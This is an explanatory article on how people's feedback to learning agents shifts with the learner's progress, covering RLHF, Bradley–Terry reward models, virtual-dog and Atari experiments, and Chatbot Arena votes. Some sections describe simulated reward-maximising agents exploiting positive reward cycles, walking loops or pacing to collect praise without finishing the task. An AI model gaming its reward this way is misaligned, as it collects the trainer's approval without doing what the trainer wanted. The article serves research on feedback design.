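# Human feedback that tracks the learner's progress rather than fixed preferences

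## What do training methods assume when a person judges an agent's behaviour?

Many artificial agents, from simulated robots to chatbots, learn partly from people's judgements of what they do. A person watches the agent act, or reads what it wrote, and marks it as good or bad, or picks the better of two attempts. A training algorithm then changes the agent so that it earns better judgements. The best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers use on large language models. Most of these algorithms assume that the same behaviour in the same situation deserves the same mark whenever it occurs. Experiments suggest, however, that people often judge an agent relative to what it did before or what they think it can do.

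A dog that used to run straight through a flowerbed to reach its bowl might one day go around the flowers, but take a much longer route than it needs to. This is an improvement on its earlier behaviour but wastes time compared with the best route, so whether the trainer should praise it depends on which comparison they use. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, gave people a virtual dog in a similar position, with green squares on a grid in place of flowers.

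### The dog in numbers

In reinforcement learning, the state is the situation the learner is in, here the dog at the garden gate, and an action is something it can do there. A policy, written π, is the rule by which the learner chooses actions. It is usually a set of probabilities, such as going through the flowers nine times in ten and taking the long detour one time in ten. A reward function gives each step a number. The return is the sum of those numbers from now on, and the learner is meant to make it as large as possible. Many algorithms shrink later rewards by a discount factor (Poole and Lee, 2021, *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback*), but the dog example doesn't need one.

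Suppose the reward function gives 10 for reaching the bowl and subtracts 1 for every step, plus a further 5 for every step on the flowers. The straight run takes four steps, two of them on flowers, so its return is 10 − 4 − 10 = −4. The long detour takes nine steps and has a return of 1, while the short way round takes six and has a return of 4.

Two kinds of value describe what the learner can expect. V^π(s) is the expected return from state s if the learner follows policy π from there. Q^π(s,a) is the expected return if it first takes action a in state s and follows π only afterwards. If the first step out of the gate settles the route, then Q is −4 for the flowerbed, 1 for the detour and 4 for the short way. V depends on the dog's habits. With the old ones it is 0.9 × (−4) + 0.1 × 1, or −3.5. The advantage is the difference between Q and V:

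A^π(s,a) = Q^π(s,a) − V^π(s)

The advantage of an action, in a given state and under a given policy, is what the learner can expect if it takes that action now, minus what it can expect on average from its usual behaviour. For the dog with the old habits, the detour has an advantage of 1 − (−3.5) = 4.5. Once the dog takes the detour every day, V rises to 1 and the advantage of the detour falls to zero. Once it has learned the short way, V is 4 and the advantage of the detour is −3. The garden, the reward function and the detour stay the same throughout. A trainer whose feedback matched the advantage would first praise the dog for taking the detour, then ignore the detour, then scold the dog for it.

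### Live feedback and comparisons

One of the two main ways people judge a learner is to watch it act and respond immediately to what it does, with a button press or a word. In their survey *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2021) call this evaluative feedback and point out that people can often tell whether a task is going well even if they could never perform it themselves.

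The other form is a comparison, in which a labeller looks at two recorded stretches of behaviour, called segments, and picks the better one. In an influential 2017 experiment by Christiano and colleagues, which Zhang and colleagues describe, the segments lasted one or two seconds, and labels on as little as 1% of the agent's actions could be enough. With language models, the labeller compares two written answers. In *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) give the example of a student who asks how to reply to a professor about a late assignment. The labeller prefers an answer that drafts a polite apology with a new deadline over one that advises the student to say they were busy and that professors have to deal with it.

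A live trainer sees the learner change from one attempt to the next, but a labeller comparing two clips or two answers may not know which version of the learner produced them, or what the learner could do a month earlier.

### From labels to a trained model

The standard RLHF recipe for language models dates from InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 model. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes it in three steps. Developers first train a general text model on roughly 10,000 example answers, so that it responds to questions instead of merely continuing the text. Next they collect comparisons of answers, on 33,000 prompts for InstructGPT, and use them to train a reward model, which reads a prompt and an answer and returns a single score. Then the language model answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes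 high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty that keeps the language model from changing too much from its starting version. In the terms of the dog example, the prompt is the state, the language model is the policy, and a whole answer counts as one action with one reward.

The reward model has to turn choices into scores. The usual bridge is the Bradley–Terry formula, which gives the probability that a labeller prefers answer A to answer B when their scores are r(A) and r(B):

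P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Two options with equal scores each have a probability of one half of being chosen. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring option's probability to about 73%, and a lead of three points raises it to about 95%. Only the gap matters, so adding the same amount to both scores leaves the probabilities unchanged. Developers fit the model by making the labellers' actual choices as probable as possible, which means minimising −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), averaged over all pairs in the dataset. For recorded behaviour, r is usually the sum of the rewards in a segment, an assumption known as the partial return model.

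Zeng and colleagues show how to derive the Bradley–Terry formula by assuming that each option has a fixed reward. Whenever labellers consider an option, they perceive its reward plus a random error, and they choose whichever option seems higher at that moment. The formula follows if the errors are independent and have a Gumbel distribution, which is a particular bell-like curve. The same labeller may choose A today and B tomorrow, but the derivation treats all such inconsistency as noise around a fixed reward. The formula has no term for labellers reliably marking an answer down as the model improves.

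Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the most popular of the methods that skip the reward model, trains the language model directly on the comparisons. Given a reward r and a penalty of strength β for straying from the original model, the best policy multiplies each answer's old probability by e^(r/β), then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Solving for r gives β times the logarithm of the new probability over the old, plus a term that is the same for every answer to that prompt. That term cancels in the Bradley–Terry formula, so developers can fit the policy without first fitting a reward. DPO still relies on the same theory of what a label means.

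### Human labels in 2026

Human judgement is now one of several sources of reward, and developers often use automatic checks when a computer can verify the result. NVIDIA's technical report *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (October 2026) describes a single training stage that mixes checked rewards with RLHF and sends each sample either to an automatic verifier or to a reward model. For competitive programming, the verifier compiles the model's code, runs it against tests, and gives a reward of 1 for full credit and 0 otherwise. This reward does not depend on how well earlier versions of the model coded.

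AI raters do much of the scoring for open-ended work, sometimes against a rubric, a list of explicit criteria for a good answer. Some of these raters still depend on human preferences. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes an earlier model in the same family, for which NVIDIA trained an AI judge on human preference data and some synthetic safety data, then used the judge for RLHF. If the people who wrote those preference labels were grading on progress, the judge may have learned to imitate grades whose standard had shifted. How much human data the leading companies use is not public. In the September 2026 version of the textbook, Lambert reports that academic studies find AI-written preference labels about as good as human ones, while the companies still treat their human data as a competitive advantage.

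### What pooling labels takes for granted

Labels also differ in when people give them. Online data are labels on behaviour that the current policy produces during training. Offline data are labels that people gave earlier, on behaviour from older policies or from different models altogether. (Usage varies. Zhang and colleagues call learning "on-line" when a trainer must be present, and Lambert notes that people who work on language models say "on-policy" loosely, for answers from the current family of models.)

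Much of the data mixes labels collected at different times. In Lambert's example of a commercial purchase, labels arrive in weekly batches over six weeks, and the buyer hopes that they are visibly improving the model by the fourth or fifth week. A team that trains on all six batches together assumes that choices from week one and week six measure the same quantity. The fitting formula averages over all pairs equally and doesn't include a label's date or how capable the model was at the time.

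Training methods assume that a label reflects something fixed about the behaviour, so labels from different times can be pooled. This assumption could fail because people change their minds about what they want. Lambert observes that reinforcement learning assumes a fixed reward for a given action in a given state, whereas human preferences drift with experience. The assumption could also fail while people's wishes stay the same, if they judge behaviour by comparison and what they compare it with changes. The dog's owner, for example, always wants the dog to reach its bowl promptly and leave the flowerbed unharmed.

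A moving standard affects some labels but not others. If a labeller compares two answers to the same prompt and subtracts the same baseline from both, the baseline cancels, because the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between the two scores. The baseline does not cancel in single marks, such as praise or a score out of five. A moving standard can also affect comparisons between segments that end in different places if the labeller also considers what the learner would do next, because a position that is hopeless for a beginner may be excellent for an expert.

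### Three baselines

A judgement therefore depends on its baseline, which could be the learner's current policy, the optimal policy, or the policy the person believes the learner has. The detour gets a different score against each.

| Baseline | What the detour is measured against | Score of the detour | What moves the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current policy | What the dog usually does now | 4.5 at first, 0 when the detour is a habit, −3 when the short way is | The dog's behaviour |
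| Optimal policy | The short way round | −3 throughout | Nothing the dog does |
| Believed policy | What the person thinks the dog usually does | 4.5 if they think it still tramples the flowers, −3 if they think it knows the short way | The person's opinion of the dog |

Feedback is policy-dependent if the rating for the same action in the same state changes when the learner's policy changes. This is true by definition when people judge actions against the learner's current policy, but not when they judge against the optimal policy. In the latter case, old and new labels can be combined as long as the task and people's idea of the best behaviour stay the same. If people judge against the policy they believe the learner follows, their feedback tracks the learner only as far as they notice what it is doing. That belief can also change when the learner has not. For example, a neighbour who has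 heard that a dog is hopeless will praise a detour that the owner no longer accepts.

Researchers have built algorithms on each of these readings. Zhang and colleagues contrast two that use live feedback. TAMER, from 2009, treats a mark as the value of the action under the trainer's ideal policy, which does not depend on the learner's current behaviour. COACH, introduced by MacGlashan and colleagues, treats a mark as the action's advantage under the learner's current policy. For comparisons of recorded behaviour, the regret model measures departures from optimal decisions, and the belief-based model uses the labeller's idea of the learner.

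The distinction between the learner's current policy and the policy the trainer believes it has is less sharp in practice than in the table. MacGlashan and colleagues point out that a trainer would have to read the learner's policy directly to give feedback that exactly matched the advantage. Trainers cannot do that, so they estimate the policy from the actions they see. The estimate may be good if the trainer has watched the dog every morning for a month, but someone who sees only two short clips and no history has to guess.

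## Do people judge an action against what the learner did before?

The virtual-dog experiment is the most direct test of this. MacGlashan and colleagues asked people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to train a dog to reach a yellow square on a grid as fast as possible without stepping on green squares. A "bad" dog walked straight across the green. An "alright" dog avoided the green by going left, then up, then on to the goal, but took longer than necessary. A "good" dog took the shortest route that avoided the green.

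The experimenters told each participant that their dog's behaviour after earlier training was bad, alright or good, and showed them examples of each behaviour. Participants then trained the dog for three episodes, each a run from the start to the goal. After every step, they set a slider that started in the middle each time. Its labels included praise and treats on one side, and scolding and a mild electric shock on the other. The experimenters coded the answers from −50 to 50, with "Do Nothing" at zero.

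This feedback didn't change the dog's behavior, because the experimenters had fixed its route in advance. For the first two episodes its behavior was bad, alright or good, depending on the participant's group. In the third episode it was alright for every group. The first step of that episode was therefore the same action from the same square in all three groups, and only the dog's history and reputation differed.

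| Dog's behaviour in the first two episodes | Mean feedback on the first step of the third | Median | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 | +24 | 22.2 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 | 24.6 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 | 20.7 |

People tended to praise the step if the dog used to trample the green and to punish it otherwise. The three groups differed on a Kruskal–Wallis test, which compares groups by the rank order of their answers (p < 0.01). In pairwise tests corrected for multiple comparisons, the bad group differed from each of the others (p < 0.01 for both), but the alright and good groups did not differ reliably.

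The evidence that feedback in the bad group was above zero, and not just less negative than in the other groups, is weaker. It comes from a one-sided test (Z = 1.71, p < 0.05), which counts only deviations in the predicted direction. A two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.09. Half the group gave the step 24 points or more, but enough people punished it to pull the mean well below that. The evidence for negative feedback is stronger in both the alright group (Z = −3.15, p < 0.01, two-sided) and the good group (Z = −2.33).

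Neither the preprint nor the conference version of the paper gives the number of participants. A rough back-calculation from the means, spreads and test statistics suggests about 15 to 20 people per group. In the conference version, MacGlashan and colleagues rename the groups "improving", "steady" and "degrading" but report the same figures.

### What were the participants comparing the dog with?

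People clearly punished an alright dog when it took its usual route for the third time. If their feedback matched the advantage, as the COACH algorithm assumes, they would have left the slider near zero.

Participants also didn't measure the step only against the best route, since they would then have punished it equally in all three groups. A mixture of the two baselines fits their feedback better. Averaging the garden detour's scores against the current and the optimal policy gives 0.75 for the dog that tramples the flowers, −1.5 for the alright dog, which always takes the detour, and −3 for the good dog, which knows the short way. These scores have the same signs as the real feedback. A mixture would still score the good dog's detour lowest, whereas participants on average punished the alright dog a little harder. With groups this small, the order of those two means could easily be due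 to chance.

People in the alright group may also have been exasperated, because they had already had two episodes in which to punish the detour and the dog took it again. Or they may have assumed that their training was working, expected the dog to do better by the third episode, and marked it down when it didn't. Advantage could account for that if it were measured against the policy people *believed* the dog had. But the published results don't report what participants expected, so one could adjust the believed policy to fit almost any result.

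The design also mixes two sources of expectation. Participants heard that their dog was bad, alright or good, and then watched it behave accordingly. Someone in the bad group may have praised the step because the dog used to trample the green, or because the experimenters had called it a bad dog. To separate these, an experimenter would have to tell people one thing and show them another. (A later study with driving videos, which primed people's beliefs about the learner, bears on the effect of reputation.)

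Finally, people may have been following a custom from animal training. In the conference text, MacGlashan and colleagues point out that behaviour analysts teach animal trainers to praise a flawed action when it improves on the old behaviour, and to punish the same action once the animal has made the improvement. Participants saw a dog on the screen and treats on the slider, and may have done the same without estimating the learner's policy.

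On any of these interpretations, feedback on the same step can be positive or negative depending on the learner's history and reputation. This is a problem for algorithms that treat feedback as a fixed property of the step. But results from three groups and one step are not enough to establish the stronger claim that people work out something like an advantage.

### Contrast with whatever came just before

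Nobody appears to have published a direct replication of the dog experiment, successful or failed, in the nine years since. The closest later test is *Yesterday's Reward is Today's Punishment* (Ramesh, Liu and colleagues, 2020), which reports six randomised trials with 900 Mechanical Turk workers. Each person watched two recordings of a program playing an Atari game and rated each from 1 (terrible) to 5 (excellent). The second recording showed a middling player, with roughly half the best attainable score. In the first, one group saw a beginner with 10% of the best attainable score and another saw an expert with 100%. A control group saw middling players both times, and the researchers used its rating of the first recording as the benchmark.

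In Pong, Beam Rider and Breakout, people rated the middling player above the benchmark if they had just seen the beginner, and below it if they had just seen the expert. Each of these groups had between 31 and 41 people after attention checks. The comparison is not perfectly matched, because the benchmark came from the first recording a person saw and the other ratings came from the second. But a simple order effect could hardly raise ratings in one group and lower them in the other.

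When Ramesh and colleagues repeated Pong with the score visible, the drop after the expert weakened (p = 0.07), but the rise after the beginner remained. They also tested middling players at different stages of training. The effect appeared with players 40% and 60% of the way through, but at 80% the groups no longer differed reliably. The researchers suspect that viewers could barely tell the 80% player from the expert, and they leave open whether the effect was absent or their five-point scale was too coarse to detect it.

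They call this a contrast effect, meaning that a judgement shifts away from what the judge has just seen. Psychologists have found the same effect in essay grading and speed dating, where there is no learner to track. Contrast could explain much of the dog result too. Suppose people would punish the detour if they saw it on its own, since the instructions asked for the fastest route. Seeing two episodes of trampling first would make the detour look better, while seeing two episodes of the same detour, as the alright group did, would not change how it looked. But seeing two episodes of the best route should then have made the detour look worse than it did to the alright group, and that did not happen.

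An experimenter could distinguish contrast from judgement of the learner by showing somebody else's dog in the first two episodes. A trainer tracking their own dog's habits should disregard the other dog, but contrast would still affect their feedback. Ramesh and colleagues did not test this, and their participants rated recordings without training anything.

### Do trainers taper their feedback or just get tired?

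Before the dog experiment, the main sign of policy-dependent feedback was that trainers seemed to give less feedback over time. *Cobot*, by Isbell, Shelton and colleagues, describes a software agent of the same name in LambdaMOO, a text-based online community. Every few minutes Cobot chose one of nine actions, such as introducing two users or starting a word game, and anyone could reward or punish it. Over five months in 2000 it took 63,123 actions and received 3,171 rewards and punishments from 254 people.

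Cobot's average reward went down, even though it was learning what its most dedicated trainers liked. One of them, User M, gave feedback 594 times and strongly preferred a word game called a roll call. Cobot learned a policy for User M that chose roll calls with a probability of 0.99. But User M gave feedback less and less often, as did another dedicated trainer, User S. Isbell and colleagues concluded that people felt no need to keep rewarding Cobot once it behaved as they wished, or to punish its occasional mistakes.

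Fading praise is consistent with trainers judging actions by their advantage, which shrinks to zero as a good action becomes a habit. Fading punishment fits poorly, because a rare blunder by a well-trained agent is far below the agent's usual standard. The blunder's advantage is therefore strongly negative, and these trainers would punish it severely.

Boredom is another possible explanation. Isbell and colleagues note that LambdaMOO users prized novelty and that a popular feature could become an irritant, in which case the users' tastes had changed and not just their baseline. Trainers also get tired, and MacGlashan and colleagues concede that fatigue could explain tapering just as well as policy-dependent feedback does, so they designed an experiment around the sign of the feedback. Everyone in it trained for the same three episodes, and a tired trainer might not move the slider but has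 no reason to switch from praise to punishment.

MacGlashan and colleagues also cite a 2012 study of Tetris for the tapering pattern, but the study supports it less than the citation suggests. In *How humans teach agents*, Knox, Glass and colleagues had students train a Tetris program by pressing keys for good and bad moves. Their main hypothesis was that people who knew they were teaching would give much less feedback once the program played reasonably well, unlike people who thought they were critiquing a recording. But the 27 teachers and 30 critics gave feedback about equally often. Knox and colleagues report tests comparing the two groups, but none comparing early feedback with late feedback.

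The second experiment is more relevant to fatigue. One version of the program chose worse moves whenever its trainer gave feedback less often. If trainers were giving less feedback only because they were tired, worse moves should not have made them give more. Across all participants, this version did not get feedback significantly more or less often than a program that always played its best. Among trainers who had taught their program to play decently, the version that chose worse moves did get more feedback, but the difference was only marginally significant (p < 0.1), with 10 people in one group and 16 in the other. Some trainers may therefore give more feedback when a program starts playing worse, but the evidence is weak.

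Later papers have sometimes treated tapering as settled. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (Arumugam, Lee and colleagues, 2019) credits MacGlashan and colleagues' user studies with showing that trainers praise good behaviour less and less as the agent comes to do it reliably. The dog experiment could not show that, because its dogs never learned from feedback and its published results cover a single step.

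### Standards that rise over months

All of these studies followed a particular learner or looked at what a judge had seen moments before, but people's standards can also shift slowly in response to a whole technology. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, a visitor writes a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous language models, and votes for one of them, a tie, or "both are bad". *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 1.26 million of these votes from May 2023 to August 2024, using only pairs of models whose versions stayed fixed.

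For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, and the average share was 17.1%. The share rose in all fourteen pairs that had plenty of votes in both years, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

Chen and colleagues describe a vote with a simple threshold model. If the voter perceives the two answers as having qualities q_A and q_B, and accepts nothing below a threshold r, then they reject both when

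max(q_A, q_B) < r

The threshold may have risen, or voters may have read more closely and spotted more flaws, which would lower the perceived q. Either would make people harder to please, and we can't tell from the votes which happened. People might instead have started asking harder questions. But controlling for the language, content, difficulty and length of the conversation only reduced the trend to 1.57 points a month, and it was still 1.30 on easy, single-question English prompts. The data don't include the text of the prompts, though, so the researchers had to rely on tags such as "complexity" and "creativity".

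Individual voters became harsher over time, so new arrivals don't fully explain the change. The share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.90 points a month among voters tracked for at least a month, and by 2.30 when the same voter judged the same pair more than a month apart. (The site identifies voters by IP address, so one "voter" may be a household or an office.) The chance that a newcomer's first recorded vote was "both are bad" also rose by 1.25 points for each month later they arrived, presumably because they had developed this standard by using AI elsewhere.

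Relative judgements held up much better. When voters did pick a winner in 2024, they chose the stronger model about two-thirds of the time, with no trend over the year. This is what one would expect if people hold both answers to the same rising standard, because a shared baseline cancels in a comparison. (The stronger model's share did fall during 2023, when there were few votes on a small set of early models.)

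Voters here cannot have been judging each model against its own past behaviour, because the models never changed and voters did not know which ones they were judging. Their standard seems to have risen as AI in general improved. By August 2024 the average model on the site would have been expected to beat the average model of May 2023 about 78% of the time, yet voters rejected both answers about as often as before (20.6% of the time, compared with 19.4%). A labeller who spends six weeks on one company's improving model could be influenced by both that model's progress and that of other models.

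Chen and colleagues also looked for a short-term contrast effect and did not find one. Voters were no harsher just after the site had happened to show them strong models. This seems to conflict with the Atari result, but Ramesh and colleagues contrasted a middling player with a beginner or an expert at the same game, and their effect faded when the difference was hard to see. Consecutive pairs of chatbots may rarely differ as much.

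People who grade a model's outputs sometimes revise their criteria as they go, which researchers call criteria drift, and these revisions can lower the standard as well as raise it. For example, a grader might begin by failing every list of names that contains an ordinary noun, find that many lists contain one, and decide to accept any list that is mostly names. This moves the standard towards what the model already does. Grades from the start and end of the session then reflect different criteria, even if the model did not change.

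Some labellers barely drift. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of writing style in language technology research, two annotators marked items from papers as annoying or not, with 80 hidden repeats each. They kept their original label on 61 and 67 repeats, and their switches into and out of "annoying" showed no clear direction. But one annotator's rate of "annoying" labels on papers from 2026 rose from 5.6% in the first batch to 10.0% in a second batch, labelled on a different day. The rate stayed flat within each batch, so a check confined to one batch would have missed the change.

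## Do people mean rewards as payoffs or as messages?

A trainer who praises a dog is trying to change what it does next, so the praise may depend on how the trainer expects the dog to take it. *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) contrasts two such expectations. When feedback is reinforcement, a treat is a payoff. The trainer expects the learner to do whatever earns the most treats, and gives them out so that the desired behaviour earns the most. When feedback is communication, a treat is a sign that the learner did what the trainer wanted. For example, parents who give a two-year-old candy for using the toilet may hope he concludes that toilets are a source of candy, or that using the toilet must be the right thing to do.

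People often respond to praise as if it were a message. *Social is special* (Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a student whose mentor praises short, clear sentences. After the student graduates, the mentor stops reading his work, but the student keeps writing that way. If he had only wanted the praise, he would have stopped, just as a forager abandons a path that no longer leads to honey.

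The two expectations produce the same feedback for simple tasks. A trainer who wants a rat to press a lever rewards the press either way. They produce different feedback when a task takes several steps and the learner can go back.

### Why a loop separates the two

Ho and colleagues define a learner for each hypothesis. The reward-maximising learner adds up the marks it expects to receive. If f is a mark between −1 and 1, and γ is the discount factor, the value of an action is

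Q(s_t, a_t) = f_t + max_π E[γf_(t+1) + γ²f_(t+2) + …]

and the learner takes the action with the highest Q. The action-signalling learner instead treats marks as evidence about a target policy π*, the behaviour that the trainer has in mind. It starts with a prior probability for each candidate policy and updates it by Bayes' rule:

P(π* | history) ∝ P(π*) × ∏ P(f_i | s_i, a_i, π*)

In each state it then takes the action most likely to be part of π*. In Ho and colleagues' implementation, a mark of f multiplies the odds that an action is correct by e^(2f). Praise (f = 0.5) multiplies the odds by about 2.7, and a biscuit (f = 1) multiplies them by about 7.4.

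The task takes place on a three-by-three grid. The dog starts at the bottom left and should walk up, up, right and right into a house at the top right. The four tiles at the bottom right are a garden, which it should stay out of. Suppose a trainer gives 1 for every correct step and −1 for every wrong one. The walk home earns 4. But the dog could also go up, up and right, then down twice through the garden, and left out of it to where it started. Leaving the garden is correct, so this loop earns four rewards and two punishments, for a total of 2, and the dog can repeat it.

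This is a positive reward cycle. With a discount factor of 0.99, circling forever is worth about 34 to the reward-maximising learner, while going home is worth about 3.9. A dog that knew it had only ten steps would still do best to walk the loop once before going home, which earns 6 points instead of the 4 for going straight home. The action-signalling learner doesn't circle, because it uses the marks only to work out which steps are correct.

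A trainer who meant the marks as payoffs could easily prevent the problem by rewarding only the last step into the house or by punishing wrong steps more heavily. So if people create such loops and leave them in place, they are probably not designing payoffs for a learner that looks ahead.

### Marks for 24 different dogs

In Experiment 1a, 39 Mechanical Turk workers each trained a "school" of 24 dogs. Each dog took one step, so that together the dogs covered every possible move on the grid. The participant responded on a slider like the one in the experiment with bad, alright and good dogs.

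To find the loops, Ho and colleagues had to decide whether, say, two scoldings cancel two praises. They asked the participants to judge whether a dog would prefer various sequences of marks to no marks at all. By these judgements, 36 of the 39 participants had produced at least one positive reward cycle. A second analysis treated each person's slider values as numerical rewards and computed what a reward-maximising learner would do. At a discount factor of 0.99, 38 of the 39 had created a loop that the learner would exploit. The six-step loop through the garden yielded an average reward of 1.20 (95% confidence interval 0.83 to 1.61).

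The wording of the slider made little difference. In Experiment 1b, 40 people used a slider labeled only with physical treatment (shock, tap, rub, biscuit), and another 40 used one labeled only with words (from harsh scolding to strong praise). Loops appeared in the marks of 36 people in the first group and 35 in the second.

It is less clear what message people were sending. Their marks fell into two large clusters and a few small ones. Fifteen people rewarded correct steps and punished wrong ones, much as the communication hypothesis predicts. Another sixteen did what Ho and colleagues call state training, rewarding any step onto the path, even one away from the house, and punishing steps into the garden. Most of these sixteen had mentioned the house when describing the task beforehand, so they had not simply misunderstood it. But a learner that took their praise to mean "that was the correct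 step" would sometimes learn to walk the wrong way. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people don't mean their marks as payoffs, but weaker evidence that a mark means "correct".

Trainers may also have thought of treats as payoffs for a short-sighted dog. In *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, a 2015 report on some of the same experiments, Ho, Littman and colleagues point out that the two learners behave alike if the reward-maximiser cares only about the next reward or punishment. They answer that nearly all participants thought a dog would accept two scoldings to get four praises afterwards. This shows that people think dogs can add up a sequence someone offers them, but not that they expect a dog to plan one.

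### Did trainers stop rewarding steps the dog had learned?

The dogs in the first experiment had no history. In Experiment 2a, 37 people trained a single dog over eight "game days". Its moves were fixed in advance, but it appeared to learn. It wandered at random for two days, improved over the next three, and was perfect on days six and seven. On day eight it walked the six-step loop.

Rewards for correct steps shrank over the days but stayed well above zero. The loop still earned 0.67 on average (95% confidence interval 0.31 to 1.06) and was net positive for 24 of the 37 participants, according to the 2015 report.

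Two perfect days may have been too few for people to stop rewarding the dog, so Experiment 2b gave 41 new participants a dog that was perfect for seven days before it walked the loop. This time the loop received 0.19, which is not reliably different from zero. But even after a week of perfect walks, people still gave each correct step about 0.43, close to the 0.5 labeled "Good dog!"

### Did they adapt when the learner went round in circles?

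In Experiment 3 the learners did learn from the marks. Ho and colleagues ran three versions, each with 180 participants divided among six learning algorithms, four that maximised reward and two that used action-signalling. Training lasted ten days of at most ten steps each, and participants expected a bonus that depended on how well the learner did on its own afterwards. The dog made some random moves in the first version but not in the second. In the third the learner was a four-year-old boy called Alex, who had to reach the bathroom without walking on a white carpet.

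Participants taught all six algorithms to stay mostly on the path, but they reliably taught the whole task only to the action-signalling learners. The reward-maximisers tended to pace about on the path, collecting praise, and never went in. All six could learn the task, since simulated trainers who rewarded the final step highly and punished mistakes succeeded with every one.

Participants did not respond by cutting the rewards for the early steps. In the first version, the two kinds of learner received nearly the same average reward (p = 0.86), and the reward-maximisers that planned ahead received slightly more than those that learned by trial and error. The planners were better at finding the loops, and participants had less success with these learners in all three versions.

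This persistence is hard to explain if people meant rewards as payoffs, since they could see the learners collecting them. It is weaker evidence of what people did intend. Someone who didn't understand why the dog kept turning back might have repeated the same marks in the hope that it would eventually understand, and they had only ten short days to find out what was wrong.

### Does a message depend on what the learner knows?

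Trainers could mean their marks as messages and still give the same message for the same step every time. In the action-signalling model, for example, the probability of a mark depends only on whether the step is correct, so the feedback is not policy-dependent.

People's feedback also differs from the advantage. If moves have certain outcomes and there is no discounting, the advantage of a step is its reward in the task, plus the value of the next state, minus the value of the present one. When the dog walks in a loop, it ends where it began, so the values cancel and the advantages add up to the task's rewards alone. That total is negative for a pointless loop through a garden. A trainer who measured every step against any fixed policy would therefore punish the loop overall, but participants in Experiment 2a rewarded it. In Experiment 2b, the advantage of a correct step was zero by the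 time the dog was perfect, yet participants still gave 0.43. Part of people's feedback seems to mean simply "that's right", and this part remains as the learner improves.

But the rewards did shrink, and the model doesn't explain that. In the 2015 report, Ho and colleagues suggest that the model may need to include the learner's history and what the trainer thinks it has learned. This matters because praise raises a learner's confidence less when it is already sure. If a learner thinks a step is as likely to be right as wrong, one word of praise at 0.5 raises its confidence from 50% to about 73%. If it is already 95% sure, the same praise raises its confidence only to about 98%. A trainer who finds praising even slightly tiresome therefore has a reason to do it less once the learner knows the step.

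Trainers also seem to notice what the learner knows. In Experiment 2a, participants rated the dog's ability at the end of each day, and their ratings tracked its true ability closely (mean correlation 0.95). The ratings tracked its day-to-day improvement less well (0.44, although the 2015 report gives 0.85 for the same experiment).

This does not establish that the dog's progress caused the rewards to shrink. Everyone's dog improved on the same schedule, so boredom is again a possible explanation. A control group with a dog that never improved would have separated the two explanations. In Experiment 2b, the dog went back to making frequent mistakes on day thirteen, which could also have helped separate them. If praise had recovered then, boredom would have been a poor explanation, but the analysis of rewards covers only days two to twelve.

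People praised a detour by a dog that used to trample the green, but punished it in a dog that had always taken the detour. Reading feedback as messages offers another explanation for this. Ho and colleagues suggest that state trainers may be teaching in stages, first "stay on the path" and then "go to the house". Such a trainer would praise the detour while the lesson was to avoid the green, and punish it once the lesson was to hurry. The sign of the feedback would change with the learner's progress, as it does with the advantage, but here the reason would be that the trainer's target had changed.

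Among people, the meaning of a mark can even reverse. Ho and colleagues describe experiments by the psychologist Wulf-Uwe Meyer and others on what they call the praise/criticism paradox. Learners took praise as good news and criticism as bad when they believed that the teacher didn't know their ability. They did the reverse when they believed that the teacher knew it, presumably because a teacher who praises a mediocre effort must expect little. Ho and colleagues therefore propose that marks should depend both on whether the action was correct and on how competent the trainer believes the learner to be. With that change, feedback as communication becomes policy-dependent, and its baseline is the policy the trainer believes the learner has.

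### What silence means

When a trainer stops praising, the learner has to interpret the silence. This rarely came up in the garden experiments, because participants had to respond to every step, and in Experiment 1a only about a tenth of their responses were close to "do nothing". Outside such experiments, silence is normal. Cobot, the agent in the online community, received about one reward or punishment for every twenty actions.

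The reward-maximising learner treats silence as a payoff of zero, so a step that used to earn praise loses its value as the praise fades. The action-signalling learner in Experiment 3 ignores silence, because silence is equally likely after a correct step and a wrong one. Fading praise therefore doesn't harm it, but when the trainer rarely gives feedback, it learns nothing from most steps.

What a learner can infer from silence depends on the trainer's habits. Ho and colleagues, citing a 2014 study by Loftin and others, note that people train in different styles. Suppose one trainer praises 80% of correct steps and never comments on wrong ones. If a learner thinks a step is equally likely to be right or wrong and then hears nothing, it should conclude that the step has only a 17% chance of being right. With a trainer who scolds 80% of wrong steps and never comments on correct ones, silence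 would mean an 83% chance that the step is right.

These inferences fail if the trainer's habits change. Suppose the first trainer praises only 10% of correct steps once the learner is competent. Silence then provides almost no information, since a step that gets no praise has a 47% chance of being right. But a learner that still assumes the old habit will count every silence as evidence against a step it has mastered. To avoid this, it would have to model how its own progress affects the trainer.

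### People who know that they are training an AI

People give marks and praise to influence a learner, whereas many training methods use ordinary choices and assume they reveal what people prefer. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023), in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, tested whether people choose differently when they know that a machine will learn from them. Ho here is Chien-Ju Ho, not Mark Ho of the garden experiments. They used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split $10 and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, both get nothing.

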